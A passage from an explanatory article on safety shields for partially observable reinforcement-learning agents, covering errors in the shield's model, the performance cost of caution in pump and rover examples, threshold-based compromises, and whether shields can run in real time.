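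The counts look reasonably careful. Two reviewers judged each paper separately, agreed on 81.5% of their ratings, and resolved ambiguous evidence in the authors' favor. But the review included only papers that were from leading venues or had many citations, and it covered only one field. Robotics researchers may do better, since their machines have obvious blind spots.

### What if the model is wrong?

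A shield can fail if its list of what can happen is incomplete. Suppose running a pump fast can crack it, but the engineers assumed that a pump is either cracked from the start or never cracks. After one clean inspection, their shield would allow fast running forever.

A mistake in the sensor model can be just as dangerous. If a shield's model had limited the error of the faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 to one degree, the tracker would have discarded the true angle and the shield would have guarded against the wrong danger.

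A shield needs much less than a full model, because it can work from a list of possible transitions without their probabilities. Engineers often know that a transition can happen long before they know how often it does, and if they are unsure whether it can happen, they can include it. Carr and colleagues prove that extra transitions never make a shield unsafe if it only has to avoid unsafe states, though they may make it more restrictive. A shield that must also keep the goal within reach needs the exact list, because a nonexistent transition could look like a way out of a dead end.

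An agent can also detect some errors in its model. If a new observation rules out every state the tracker lists as possible, the model must be wrong, and engineers can program the agent to stop or call for help when this happens. This check won't catch a hazard that nobody listed and no instrument detects.

An agent that learns the safety cost from experience does not need a complete list, but it must cause some harm to learn about it. Zaccaria and colleagues leave safe exploration to future work. Training in more varied conditions helps for the same reason it weakened misleading cues, but only with hazards that occur in those conditions.

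### Is caution worth its price?

A shield can be too cautious when harm is rare. If only one pump in a million were cracked, the shield would still require every pump to be inspected, and the owner would give up a million units of reward to prevent a single loss of 60. A limit on expected harm suits this case much better, because the expected harm of running fast would be only 0.00006 per pump.

Carr and colleagues found a similar problem in Refuel, where a rover's movements are uncertain and the shield sends it back to refuel whenever it might otherwise run out. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never reached its goal in time, while an unshielded rover risked running out of fuel and often arrived in under 13 steps. The difference shrank in longer episodes because the shielded rover had time for several attempts.

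The measured loss in performance from shielding also depends on how much weight the score gives to failure. The unshielded rover did better only on a score that gave little weight to running out of fuel. Similarly, the short-sighted pump controller's loss is 0.67 only when the calculation gives almost no weight to the failure.

A designer can also choose something between the two methods. One option is to remove the shield gradually, which left a few unsafe episodes in the grid tasks. Another is to have the tracker drop states whose probability falls below a threshold such as one in a million. A pump controller could then run the pump fast after enough reassuring readings, but the shield would no longer guarantee safety, and the engineers would need to know the probabilities, which the original shield does not require.

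### Can a shield keep up in real time?

Even a model with 37 states, the size of the smallest Obstacle grid, has about 137 billion possible sets of states. Searching through them while a car approaches a crossing would take too long.

However, the search happens before the agent starts. While the agent runs, the tracker only updates one set, and the shield only checks which actions are safe given that set. This should be fast for a few thousand states, but neither shield paper reports the time per decision. Their grids are also far simpler than a street, where positions and speeds vary continuously and new road users keep arriving.

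Robots can use a cruder version of the same idea. Kim and colleagues' filter for hidden obstacles is fast because it tracks whole areas instead of individual states. The areas include some places where no obstacle could be, so the robot is more cautious than it needs to be.

Delayed observations make any shield more restrictive. If the latest image is half a second old, the tracker has to include everything that could have happened since, so the shield can allow fewer actions. An agent that reasons for many seconds before each move, as some language models do, would therefore need a separate, faster component to apply the shield when the agent acts.
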